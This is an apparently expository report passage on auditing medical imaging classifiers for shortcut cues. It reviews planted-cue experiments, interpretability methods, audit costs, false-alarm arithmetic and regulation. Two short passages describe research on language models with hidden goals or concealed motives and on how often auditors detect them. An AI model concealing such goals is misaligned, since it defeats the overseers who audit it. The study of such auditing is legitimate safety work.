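If an auditor finds no shortcut in a hospital's model, either the model has none or the method missed it, and the hospital can't tell which. Researchers can measure how often a method misses shortcuts by planting them. They train some models on data in which a chosen cue predicts the answer and others on data in which it doesn't, then give all the models to an auditor who doesn't know the cue. They count how many faulty models the auditor correctly identifies and how many sound models are wrongly flagged, which are false alarms.

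In the running example, a hospital could put the portable-scanner label on every training film with fluid and on no others. It would then need to check that the model had learned to use the label, by adding it to films without fluid and seeing whether the answer changes to "effusion". This check is needed because some models ignore a planted cue, and an auditor would be right to report that such a model doesn't rely on it.

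An auditor who already suspects the label may only want to confirm that the model relies on it, while one with no particular suspicion wants to discover what the model relies on. Published tests show that several methods can confirm that a model relies on a visible cue, and that a few can sometimes discover such a cue. A hospital about to use the model would like to certify that it relies on no shortcut, but none of the tests shows that a method can do this.

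### People who didn't know the cue

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted cues in the training images of classifiers for hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog breeds. The cue was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and it always appeared with one class. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to other images switched more than 85% of its answers to that class. In sound models, the rate was below 10% for every cue and class.

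They tested three kinds of explanation. Heat maps colour each pixel by its estimated effect on the answer. Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on the answer. For TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), the user supplies examples of a concept, such as striped images, and a linear probe finds the concept's direction $v$ in a layer's activations. TCAV then measures how quickly the class score $s$ changes as the activation $a$ moves in that direction, which is $\nabla s(a) \cdot v$.

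When the researchers looked for a particular cue, heat maps and TCAV both detected the tag and the stripes, but neither was reliable for the blur. The heat maps also seemed prone to false alarms. The researchers scored each map by its similarity to an ideal map that marks only the cue. With the simplest kind of heat map, the maps scored 0.71 for dog-breed models that relied on the tag and 0.76 for those that ignored it.

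They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some participants about possible shortcuts and told the others nothing. The median answers were:

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
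|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, heat maps and TCAV lowered people's confidence in the faulty model, but not enough for them to reject it. The only group that rejected it had both a warning and TCAV, which tests only the concepts someone supplies. Among people who saw no explanation, the warning lowered ratings of sound and faulty models equally, so it did not help them tell the two apart.

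Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) objected to the similarity scores in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. In a toy task, heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure for known cues, while perfect ones scored 1.000. The comparison of 0.71 with 0.76 is therefore weak evidence of false alarms, though the objection doesn't affect the results from the 200 participants.

Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human reader with a trained classifier. For each of three cues, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models on pictures of simple shapes. Given an explanation from one model, the classifier predicted whether that model was faulty or sound. On models it wasn't trained on, it was right 71% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the cue was a small square in the corner, the classifier was often right even when the heat maps came from images without the square.

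The explanations evidently contained information that people had failed to use, just as a layer can contain information that a weak reader can't extract. But the classifier had learned from 70 faulty models with the same cue. An auditor who had built a collection of models that rely on a cue could use this approach to confirm that another model relies on it, but not to discover a new cue.

### A coloured patch in four layers

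Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Cluster Paths*, looked for a planted cue in the layers of a small network. They trained it to tell cats from dogs, with a red patch on most of the cat pictures and a blue patch on most of the dog pictures. It was right 96.5% of the time on new pictures with the same pattern, but only 54% of the time after they randomised the colours, which shows that it relied on the patch.

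They then sorted the activations at each of four layers into two or three groups of similar ones, without using the labels. Each picture's path is the list of groups it falls into. Three paths covered all but three of 10,000 pictures:

| Path | Pictures | Cats | Dogs | Patch colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 1 → 1 → 1 | 4,578 | 52 | 4,526 | blue on 4,576 |
| 1 → 0 → 0 → 0 | 4,572 | 4,531 | 41 | red on 4,567 |
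| 1 → 0 → 0 → 2 | 847 | 416 | 431 | mixed |

Patch colour nearly always matched the animal, so a network that recognised the animals would have produced a similar table. The exceptions show that the network grouped the cats in the first path by colour rather than by animal, since at least 50 of those 52 cats had a blue patch.

This result clearly confirms a cue that Kroeger and Bindschaedler knew about. Someone who didn't know might well notice a bright patch in each path's pictures, but a slight blur would be much harder to spot. The experiment tested only one network, which was faulty, so it gives no false-alarm rate. The paths also show that the patch colour can be read from the layers, but not that the network uses it.

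### Sorting heat maps to find unexpected cues

Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, also sorts images into groups, but by what affected the network's answer. It computes a heat map for every image, either of the pixels or of an internal layer, and places similar maps close together. A person then has to work out what each group has in common. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, tested it on nine versions of five image collections. For eight versions, they selected images so that a cue agreed with one or both classes, with only 10 exceptions among the 500 images in each such class. They used the ninth, of ovarian follicles, as it was.

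| Images | Cue | Versions with usable groups | Lowest accuracy in any group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic squares | background brightness | 2 of 2 | 81.8% |
| Smiling or not | opacity of a watermark | 1 of 2 | 20.0% |
| Blond or not | person's gender | 0 of 2 | |
| Cancerous or healthy tissue | hospital's colour cast | 1 of 2 | 64.5% |
| Growth stage of ovarian follicles | size of the follicle | 1 of 1 | 63.4% |

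Accuracy is the share of images in a group that SpRAy sorted correctly by the cue. It was consistently high only for the squares. Automatic sorting almost never produced usable groups, so the researchers outlined the groups by hand after trying many settings. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the cue would have reached the same result.

SpRAy did find two cues that nobody had planted. In one version of the tissue data, it grouped images by a black bar that covered part of some pictures and, by chance, appeared only in the healthy class. In the hair data, it grouped people by background colour. These are the best examples here of finding an unsuspected cue, although Delzer and Bender didn't test whether the models relied on either one. The black bar also hid the known cue, so an auditor might have reported the bar, removed it and wrongly declared the model sound.

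Delzer and Bender also compared five ways of repairing the models, most of which require knowing which images contain the cue. The most consistently effective was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which doesn't require this. It edits each image just enough to change the model's answer, and an expert then judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If the edit only made a watermark bolder, the expert says no, and the edited image is added to the training data with its original label. Such an edit shows both a cue and its effect on the model's answer, so it could also help an auditor who doesn't suspect any particular cue.

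In this study, a second network trained on unbiased data stood in for the expert. On one version of the squares, the repair raised average accuracy across the four combinations of class and cue from 51.1% to 94.5%. On one version of the tissue data, the average stayed at 75.4%, and accuracy in the worst combination fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. The data for checking the repair contained only two images of each rare combination, and a hospital with similarly few examples might not notice such a failure.

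### Where a model looked and what it took from there

Radiologists can compare a heat map of a chest X-ray with their own markings. A 2022 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* tested seven heat-map methods this way. According to the summary in *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, Grad-CAM, a popular method, did best, but all seven differed significantly from the human benchmark. Heat maps for newer vision-language models did no better in *Attention Without Grounding*.

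A heat map can mark the right place even when the model used a shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a drain, a tube that often crosses the lung on the X-ray. A heat map that highlights that area looks the same whether the model used the edge of the lung or the tube. In the running example, a bright spot over the printed label would be suspicious, but one at the base of the lung wouldn't prove that the model had recognised fluid.

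Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, measured the effect of each part of an image more directly. Their models cut a picture into 196 patches. The researchers removed one patch $k$ at a time and recorded how far the model's confidence in the correct answer fell, from $p$ to $p_{-k}$. They then compared the largest fall outside a box drawn around the object with the largest fall inside it:

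$$\Delta_k = p - p_{-k}, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{\max_{k \text{ outside}} \Delta_k}{\max_{k \text{ inside}} \Delta_k}$$

If removing part of a watermark lowers the confidence by 0.30 and removing any patch of the object lowers it by at most 0.10, the score is 3. The method removes the patch before the first layer without putting a grey square in its place, so none of the patch's content can remain at other positions.

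On about 26,000 photographs that all three models classified correctly, the model trained on labels had an average score of 0.64, and the two first trained without labels averaged 0.35 and 0.68. The method can also discover cues, since high scores led the researchers to watermarks they hadn't been told about. In mammograms, it found that some predictions depended on tissue outside the breast area.

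A high score can also be a false alarm. For the model trained on labels, "space bar" had the highest average score of any class, 4.99. The rest of the keyboard lies outside the box, but it is reasonable evidence for a space bar. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the score measures reliance on anything outside the box, which needn't be a shortcut. The score can also miss a real shortcut, which is more serious in a hospital. A drain that crosses the lung lies inside the radiologist's box, so a model that relied on it would get a reassuringly low score. The method could also miss a watermark that covers several patches if any one of them is enough for the model to reach its answer. None of these experiments used a planted cue, so the rate of either error is unknown.

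*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) also maps where shortcuts lie in an image. Its method starts from sensitive attributes that the auditor already knows, so it is better suited to confirming a suspected shortcut than to discovering an unknown one.

### AI agents that grade learned features

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), Fel, Kowal and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire used the drain as the planted cue. They selected 1,152 training images from CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays. Half showed both a pneumothorax and a drain, and half showed neither, so the drain perfectly predicted pneumothorax. Their classifier had an image encoder called RAD-DINO, which they left unchanged, and one linear layer that turned the encoder's 768 numbers into an answer.

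They tested it on films with all four combinations of pneumothorax and drain. In the worst of the four groups, it was right only 33.3% of the time, which confirms that it had learned the shortcut. To see whether AI agents could recognise the shortcut, Fel and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the encoder's output, which gave a dictionary of 12,288 learned features.
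2. They kept the 120 features whose peak strength best separated training films with a pneumothorax from those without.
3. For each feature, they made a montage of the five films on which it was strongest, with the active patches highlighted.
4. An agent, Claude Opus 5.5, described the highlighted structure and scored it from 0 (evidence of pneumothorax) to 10 (clearly a spurious cue).

The researchers tried two prompts. In the first, they told the agent that every pneumothorax case in the training data had a drain, and also asked how specifically each feature marked a tube. They kept the 24 features that scored at least 8 as tubes. In the second, they didn't mention drains and asked only for cues that aren't evidence of pneumothorax. This gave 38 features scoring at least 8, including 18 of the 24. The other 20 included features for heart monitor wires, the black strip at the edge of the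 film, and printed text giving the patient's position or the use of a portable scanner, which is almost exactly the label in the running example.

The second prompt came closer to discovery, but it still gave hints by listing medical devices, image borders, printed text and positioning as typical spurious cues. The agent therefore had to recognise examples of familiar problems, which is easier than noticing a kind of problem that nobody has described.

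### What the researchers did with the scores

Fel and colleagues used the selected features to repair the classifier. They ranked 600 films by how strongly these features responded, separately for patients with and without a pneumothorax. In each list, they compared the top 40% with the bottom 40%. The average difference between the encoder's outputs gave a direction $v$ for the shortcut. They then trained the linear layer again with a penalty on using that direction. If $w$ stands for the layer's weights and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, the simplest version minimises

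$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \lambda\,(w \cdot v)^2$$

The product $w \cdot v$ is how much the classifier's score changes when the encoder's output moves one unit along $v$. If the product is zero, moving along $v$ doesn't change the score, even though the drain can still be detected in the encoder's output. Eight directions worked better than one, perhaps because drains vary in side, course and position.

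For comparison, the researchers trained the same layer on films with equal numbers of all four combinations, which raised the worst group's accuracy from 33.3% to 56.0%. Several versions that used the agents' scores matched or exceeded this, and the agent that hadn't been told about drains did about as well as the one that had. So the agents had found features good enough to recover most of the lost accuracy.

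However, an accuracy of 56.0% in the worst group is little better than guessing. Each group also has only 25 test patients, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 37% to 73%, so a lead of a few points over the comparison could easily be due to chance. The process also used information about drains that a hospital may not have. The 600 films were split equally between those with and without a drain, and the researchers chose their settings by checking accuracy on validation films labelled for drains.

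The gain in accuracy doesn't show how often the agents misjudged a feature, because the repair combines all the selected features and a few wrong ones may do little harm. The overlap between the two selections gives a rough idea. If all 24 features from the first prompt mark tubes, the second prompt missed six of them, or a quarter. An agent may also misjudge a feature because it sees only five films. A feature that responds to the drain in those five might respond to the edge of a collapsed lung in others.

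More importantly, the agents never examined the classifier. The features came from the unchanged encoder, and the researchers chose the 120 candidates by comparing them with the training labels. The candidates and scores would have been the same even if the classifier had ignored drains. The agents found cues that the classifier could use. The separate accuracy test showed that it did use the drain, but no comparable test shows whether it also used the heart-monitor wires or the printed text.

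### Counting false alarms

*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) gives the clearest count of both shortcuts found and false alarms. The researchers trained ten classifiers to recognise sounds such as applause. For five of them, the target sound always came with a second sound in the training data, for example applause with laughter. Four of those five did significantly worse when the second sound was absent, so they had learned the shortcut. The fifth, which was trained to recognise dogs from recordings that also had a ticking clock, had not learned it.

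Their method treats the classifier as a black box. It silences short stretches of each recording to find which matter most. Six audio-language models then describe those stretches, and another language model searches for recurring descriptions. The researchers kept a description if at least three of the six supported it.

The method correctly identified laughter, male speech and speaking as the shortcuts in three of the four faulty classifiers. For the fourth, which relied on wind, it gave only "continuous sound". It didn't identify the planted sound for any of the six classifiers that hadn't learned the shortcut. The method also improves on a heat map because it describes what the classifier may have used as well as when it occurred.

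Unlike an auditor, though, Bolaños and colleagues knew which sounds had been planted when they scored the results. For an applause classifier trained without laughter, the method listed "applause", "crowd noise", "beep" and "explosion". The "explosion" was mislabeled applause, but the crowd noise was real and could have been an unplanned shortcut. An auditor would have had to investigate both, so by that stricter standard the method raised at least one false alarm.

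### Clearing a sound model

Certification requires an auditor who can examine a sound model and conclude that it has no fault. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tested this with language models, some of which had a hidden goal or habit. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read 200 answers from each model without a list of possible faults. In one condition, a prompt forbade the models to deny having a goal. The auditor then rarely concluded that a model without a hidden goal had none, and tended to report something vague and harmless that could describe almost any model. It saw only answers, not activations, but an auditor who expects to find something could interpret learned features in the same way.

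Probes can raise false alarms too. After Fel and colleagues repaired the classifier, a probe would detect the drain in the encoder's output exactly as well as before, although the classifier had largely stopped relying on it. An auditor who treated anything a probe could detect as a fault would reject the repaired classifier.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a model doesn't use a shortcut because a probe finds no sign of it. In another experiment, Fel and colleagues trained a model to classify birds in pictures where land birds always appeared on land and water birds on water. At one layer, they removed the background information that a linear probe could detect. A new linear probe then reached an AUC of only 0.59, close to guessing, but a nonlinear one stayed above 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes could detect the background again.

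Even a perfect score on planted cues would be only limited evidence that a method is reliable. Suppose an auditor identifies all ten faulty models in a blind test and flags none of the sound ones. A method that misses a quarter of such faults would still find all ten about 6% of the time, so the test can't rule out a miss rate that high. The test also covers only the cues that someone thought to plant. An auditor who finds every printed label may still miss a blurred background, a difference in how patients lie, or the word "effusion" in a note about a knee.

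## What an audit of a deployed model costs, needs and misses

Researchers who plant a cue have the model, its training images and plenty of time, but a hospital that buys an X-ray model often has none of these. The hospital sends off the film and the note and gets an answer back, so what it can check depends first on what the maker lets it see.

### What each kind of access allows

| Access | What an auditor can do | What stays out of reach |
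|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Swap or remove the film or the note and compare answers | Where in the model information disappeared; cues nobody thought to change |
| Activations | Train probes, feature dictionaries and image decoders | Patching, or any other test that runs later layers on altered activations |
| Weights | All of the above, plus lenses, patching, erasing, exact recovery of the note, and verbalisers built from copies of the model | Which cues went with which diseases in training |
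| Training data | Count how often a cue accompanies a disease; trace a fault to bad examples | Whether the model learned the cue |

An auditor without the weights can still use recorded activations, because training a decoder such as the one from Perera and colleagues requires only pairs of images and activations. But an auditor who can only read activations, not change them, can't test inside the model which evidence it relied on.

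A customer of a closed model usually gets only its answers, but swapping inputs still works and costs little. Checking 10,000 cases for the influence of the note takes 10,000 extra runs with the note removed. The two-by-two test also needs the probability of each answer. If the maker doesn't supply it, the hospital can estimate it by asking the same question many times and counting the answers.

Some outside evaluators now get more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced employee-like access for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can require them to redact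 some sensitive findings but can't veto their conclusions. In November 2026, OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators were free to share their main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The evaluators were allowed to disclose this, so readers know that the public evidence is incomplete, but they have to take much of the reasoning on trust. The assessment concerned the speed of AI research, so it doesn't show how well an evaluator with this access could trace a single answer through a model's layers.

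### What the readings cost

The cost of reading a layer depends heavily on the method. For Gemma 3 4B, with a dictionary of 16,384 features and a verbaliser that writes 300 tokens per activation, the approximate figures are:

| Method | Numbers to train, one layer | Numbers to train, all 34 layers | Output per case, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 2,561 | 87,000 | 356 scores |
| Feature dictionary | 84 million | 2.9 billion | 356 lists of active features |
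| Natural language autoencoder | 7 billion | 210 billion | 107,000 tokens of text |

The figure in the last row is so large because each layer needs its own pair of model copies. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the method as compute-intensive because training uses reinforcement learning on both copies, and describing each activation then takes hundreds of tokens. The paper describes the method as impractical for reading every token of a long transcript or for large-scale monitoring during training.

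The computing is affordable if each case consists of one film and one short note. At an assumed price of one dollar per million tokens, describing one layer for 10,000 cases would cost about $1,100, and describing all 34 layers about $36,000, excluding training. People's time is the bigger problem. If each description takes 20 seconds to read, the 356 descriptions of one layer take two hours per case, or about 20,000 hours for 10,000 cases. An auditor therefore has to read the descriptions at only a few positions, or have another model read them and accept its errors as well.

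Feature dictionaries produce less text, but Anthropic notes that trained researchers still have to interpret the output. A probe gives a single score, and most of the work is having radiologists label the films used to train it.

The staff time for a whole investigation is harder to estimate. METR's assessment is a rough guide to scale, although it wasn't an interpretability audit. It took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about 1,100 hours of work by people who had interviews and internal data available on site.

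Even a well-equipped investigation often fails. In Anthropic's test on a model with a concealed motive, AI agents with a natural language autoencoder but without access to its training data found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts. Agents with other interpretability tools succeeded less than 3% of the time. At a success rate of 12% to 15%, ten independent attempts would have a 72% to 80% chance of finding the motive at least once. The auditor would then have up to ten different explanations and need another way to tell which was correct.

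### When the maker updates the model

A probe or verbaliser learns what the numbers in one model mean, and further training can change those meanings. Suppose a layer has only two numbers, the activation for fluid is (3, 0), and the probe reads the first number. After an update, the same film gives (0, 3), and the later layers have adapted to use the second number. The model recognises fluid as well as before, but the probe's score has dropped from 3 to 0.

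Small model updates may reduce trained readers' accuracy much less than large updates do. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles only on the original models, yet the oracles could still read some secret words in fine-tuned versions. A replacement model with a different architecture would almost certainly need new readers.

The hospital can check whether the reader still works by keeping a few hundred labelled films and running them through the model and the reader after every update. If a probe's accuracy has fallen, retraining it takes little computing. A verbaliser's failure is harder to notice, because its descriptions may sound just as fluent when they no longer match the activations. It is also harder to retrain, because the reinforcement learning has to be repeated.

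The hospital has to know about an update before it can audit the updated model. In the United States, a maker can change a model without a new submission if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has already authorised a plan for those changes. A purchase contract should therefore require notice of every change to the weights, including those covered by such a plan.

### Why most flags would be wrong

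Suppose a hospital has 10,000 cases and the knee note, or one like it, drives the answer in 2% of them. A check on the layers catches 90% of these cases and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It catches 180 of the 200 real cases and also flags 490 of the other 9,800:

$$P(\text{note drove the answer} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.90 \times 200}{0.90 \times 200 + 0.05 \times 9{,}800} = \frac{180}{670} \approx 0.27$$

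Nearly three quarters of the flags are false alarms, although the check classifies about 95% of cases correctly. If the note drove only 0.2% of answers, the check would raise 517 flags, of which only 18 (3.5%) would be correct. If the note drove 2% of answers, as in the original case, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 1.8% for half the flags to be correct.

The flags can still help the auditor choose which cases to examine. Staff would need about 112 hours to review 670 flags at ten minutes each. Rerunning the model on the flagged cases without the note would remove many false alarms, but rerunning it on all 10,000 cases would also find most of the 20 that the check missed. Rerunning every case is therefore the better choice when the auditor already suspects the note.

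An auditor who only wants the overall rate can correct for the errors. The check flags 6.7% of cases, more than three times the true rate, and the correction is

$$\frac{0.067 - 0.05}{0.90 - 0.05} = 0.02$$

This works only if the error rates are accurate. If the check really flags 6% of unaffected cases, the same 670 flags would mean that the note drives only 0.8% of answers. If the 90% detection rate comes from catching 18 of 20 planted cases, its 95% interval runs from 68% to 99%, so the check might catch anywhere from 137 to 198 of the 200 cases.

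### Another hospital's films and notes

The error rates are also specific to the hospital that supplied the data. Suppose doctors at a second hospital paste old diagnoses into every note, and the check flags 15% of unaffected cases there. If 2% of cases are still affected, it would raise 1,650 flags, and only 11% would be correct. Differences in scanners, printed labels and the mix of patients can change the error rates too. Zech and colleagues' network could tell two hospital systems apart almost perfectly from their X-rays, so a probe trained at one site could easily pick up something peculiar to that site.

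The second hospital should therefore measure the false-alarm rate on its own cases. To estimate a rate of about 5% to within two percentage points, it needs around 460 cases in which the note didn't drive the answer. It can identify them by running the model with and without the note and checking whether the answer changes. No radiologist has to label these cases, because it doesn't matter whether the answer is right.

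Changing the films can also change how easy the model is to interpret. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that the choice of inputs matters when judging whether a model is understandable. A feature that seems to stand for "white cloth" in everyday photographs may also respond to fluid in X-rays, and an auditor who studied only the photographs would miss that.

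### Are neural networks "already clean"?

A natural language autoencoder for one layer reads 356 of the 12,104 activations that Gemma 3 4B's decoder produces for the film and the note, or about 3%, and it captures those imperfectly. Feature dictionaries also miss information. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that when a dictionary's reconstruction replaced one layer's activations, the model usually predicted text no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing. The conversion to computing is uncertain, and dictionaries may have improved since, but what the reconstructions left out clearly mattered to the models of the time.

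Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) gives a much more hopeful account. It concerns neurons, the individual units of the small network that processes each position within a layer. Many researchers had come to believe that neurons mix unrelated concepts because a network has more concepts to store than neurons to store them in. This idea, called superposition, is one reason they train feature dictionaries instead of studying neurons directly.

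Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, helped establish this view but now thinks it rested on a misreading. One famous neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata says the neuron detects a V shape common to both. When he changed InceptionV1's architecture but kept its size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret.

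Cammarata treats the positive and negative activations of each neuron in the language model Qwen3-32B as separate units, which he calls poles. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He calls his essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on where one sets the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing.

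Later experiments support part of this. The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), found neurons to be sparse, describable and predictable. In one Qwen model, keeping only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in each layer raised the prediction error by 2.9%. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic looked at what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron added "John" both for the author of a Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper. But in about 99% of the cases they sampled, a neuron didn't contribute two unrelated concepts at the same time.

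Critics mostly doubt how much this achieves. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that he also thinks it uses the word "readable" too loosely. Cammarata replied that some readers have taken his claims too far and that nobody yet knows how much combinations of neurons matter.

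The 90% and the 0.01% can both be roughly right, just as someone might be able to name nearly every part of an engine but not say why it stalled. The number of parts is another difficulty. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token if prediction error could rise by at most 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. An explanation of one answer from a large model may therefore have to cover far more neurons, even if each has a clear label.

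"One main job" may also be too broad a category for the film and the note. Cammarata thinks neurons develop by adding related meanings, as when one that detected "diy" also came to detect "do it yourself". In the same way, a neuron for fluid in the chest could come to detect fluid in the knee. He might reasonably count the knee as an extension of the same job, but the auditor needs to know whether fluid in the chest or in the knee made the neuron respond.

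Readable neurons wouldn't make the usual readings of layer 20 reliable either. Probes, lenses and verbalisers mostly read the residual stream, the sum that each layer passes to the next. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this stream, unlike the neurons, to store extra concepts in overlapping directions, because it needs compression much more. If so, an auditor's probe could still confuse two kinds of effusion even if Cammarata is right about neurons. His work is a good reason to try reading neurons directly in an audit, but it doesn't yet reduce the number of tests an auditor has to run.

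### When the note is the better source

A doctor still has to decide whether the model should have used the note. Suppose one side of the chest is completely white on the X-ray. This could be a large effusion, or the fluid that normally fills the space after a surgeon removes a lung. If the note mentions the operation, the model should use that information. A check for reliance on the note would flag this case just as it flags the knee injury.

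Some of the 180 correct flags in the earlier example could therefore reflect good reasoning. This is likely with models such as GPT-5, which in Restrepo and colleagues' tests judged chest X-rays more accurately from the text than from the scan. Before running the check, radiologists should write down which kinds of text are allowed to influence which findings. Otherwise, they may be tempted to excuse reliance on the note whenever the answer is correct.

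These rules will have hard cases. Fluid on the lung is more likely in a bedridden patient, so it is sensible for the model to give some weight to a note that the patient is bedridden, but the note gives much the same information as the portable-scanner label. Whether the model may use the note depends on the question. A doctor who wants the most likely diagnosis may welcome its use, but one who wants an independent reading of the film to compare with the patient's history would want the model to ignore it.

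### What regulators ask for

In the United States, the FDA regulates software that analyses medical images as a medical device. Federal law exempts some software that advises doctors if they can independently review the basis of its recommendations. The exemption doesn't cover image analysis, so the maker of an X-ray model can't qualify for it by explaining the model's answers.

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that makers describe a model's inputs, outputs, data, performance and known limitations. The transparency principles the FDA published with the Canadian and British regulators in 2024 also cover a model's logic, but only "when available". Both documents are nonbinding, and neither recommends providing evidence from a model's activations.

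The EU AI Act classes AI in medical devices as high-risk if the device needs an outside conformity assessment, as X-ray diagnosis software generally does. The maker's technical documentation must describe the system's general logic and main design choices. Where applicable, the instructions must also cover the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. These requirements don't oblige the maker to show what a particular answer relied on. The Act gives people a right to an explanation of some individual decisions, but that right applies to a separate list of uses and doesn't cover a system that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

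One provision of the Act lets the outside body that assesses the device request access to the trained model, including its parameters, if all other reasonable ways of checking conformity have proved insufficient. The body could then get evidence from inside the model by running any test that needs the parameters, including patching, though the Act doesn't require it to.

As of late 2026, these duties don't apply to makers of medical devices. The Act as adopted in 2024 had them starting in August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028 at the latest. Until they apply, a hospital that wants probabilities, recorded activations or a supervised patching test has to negotiate with the maker for them.
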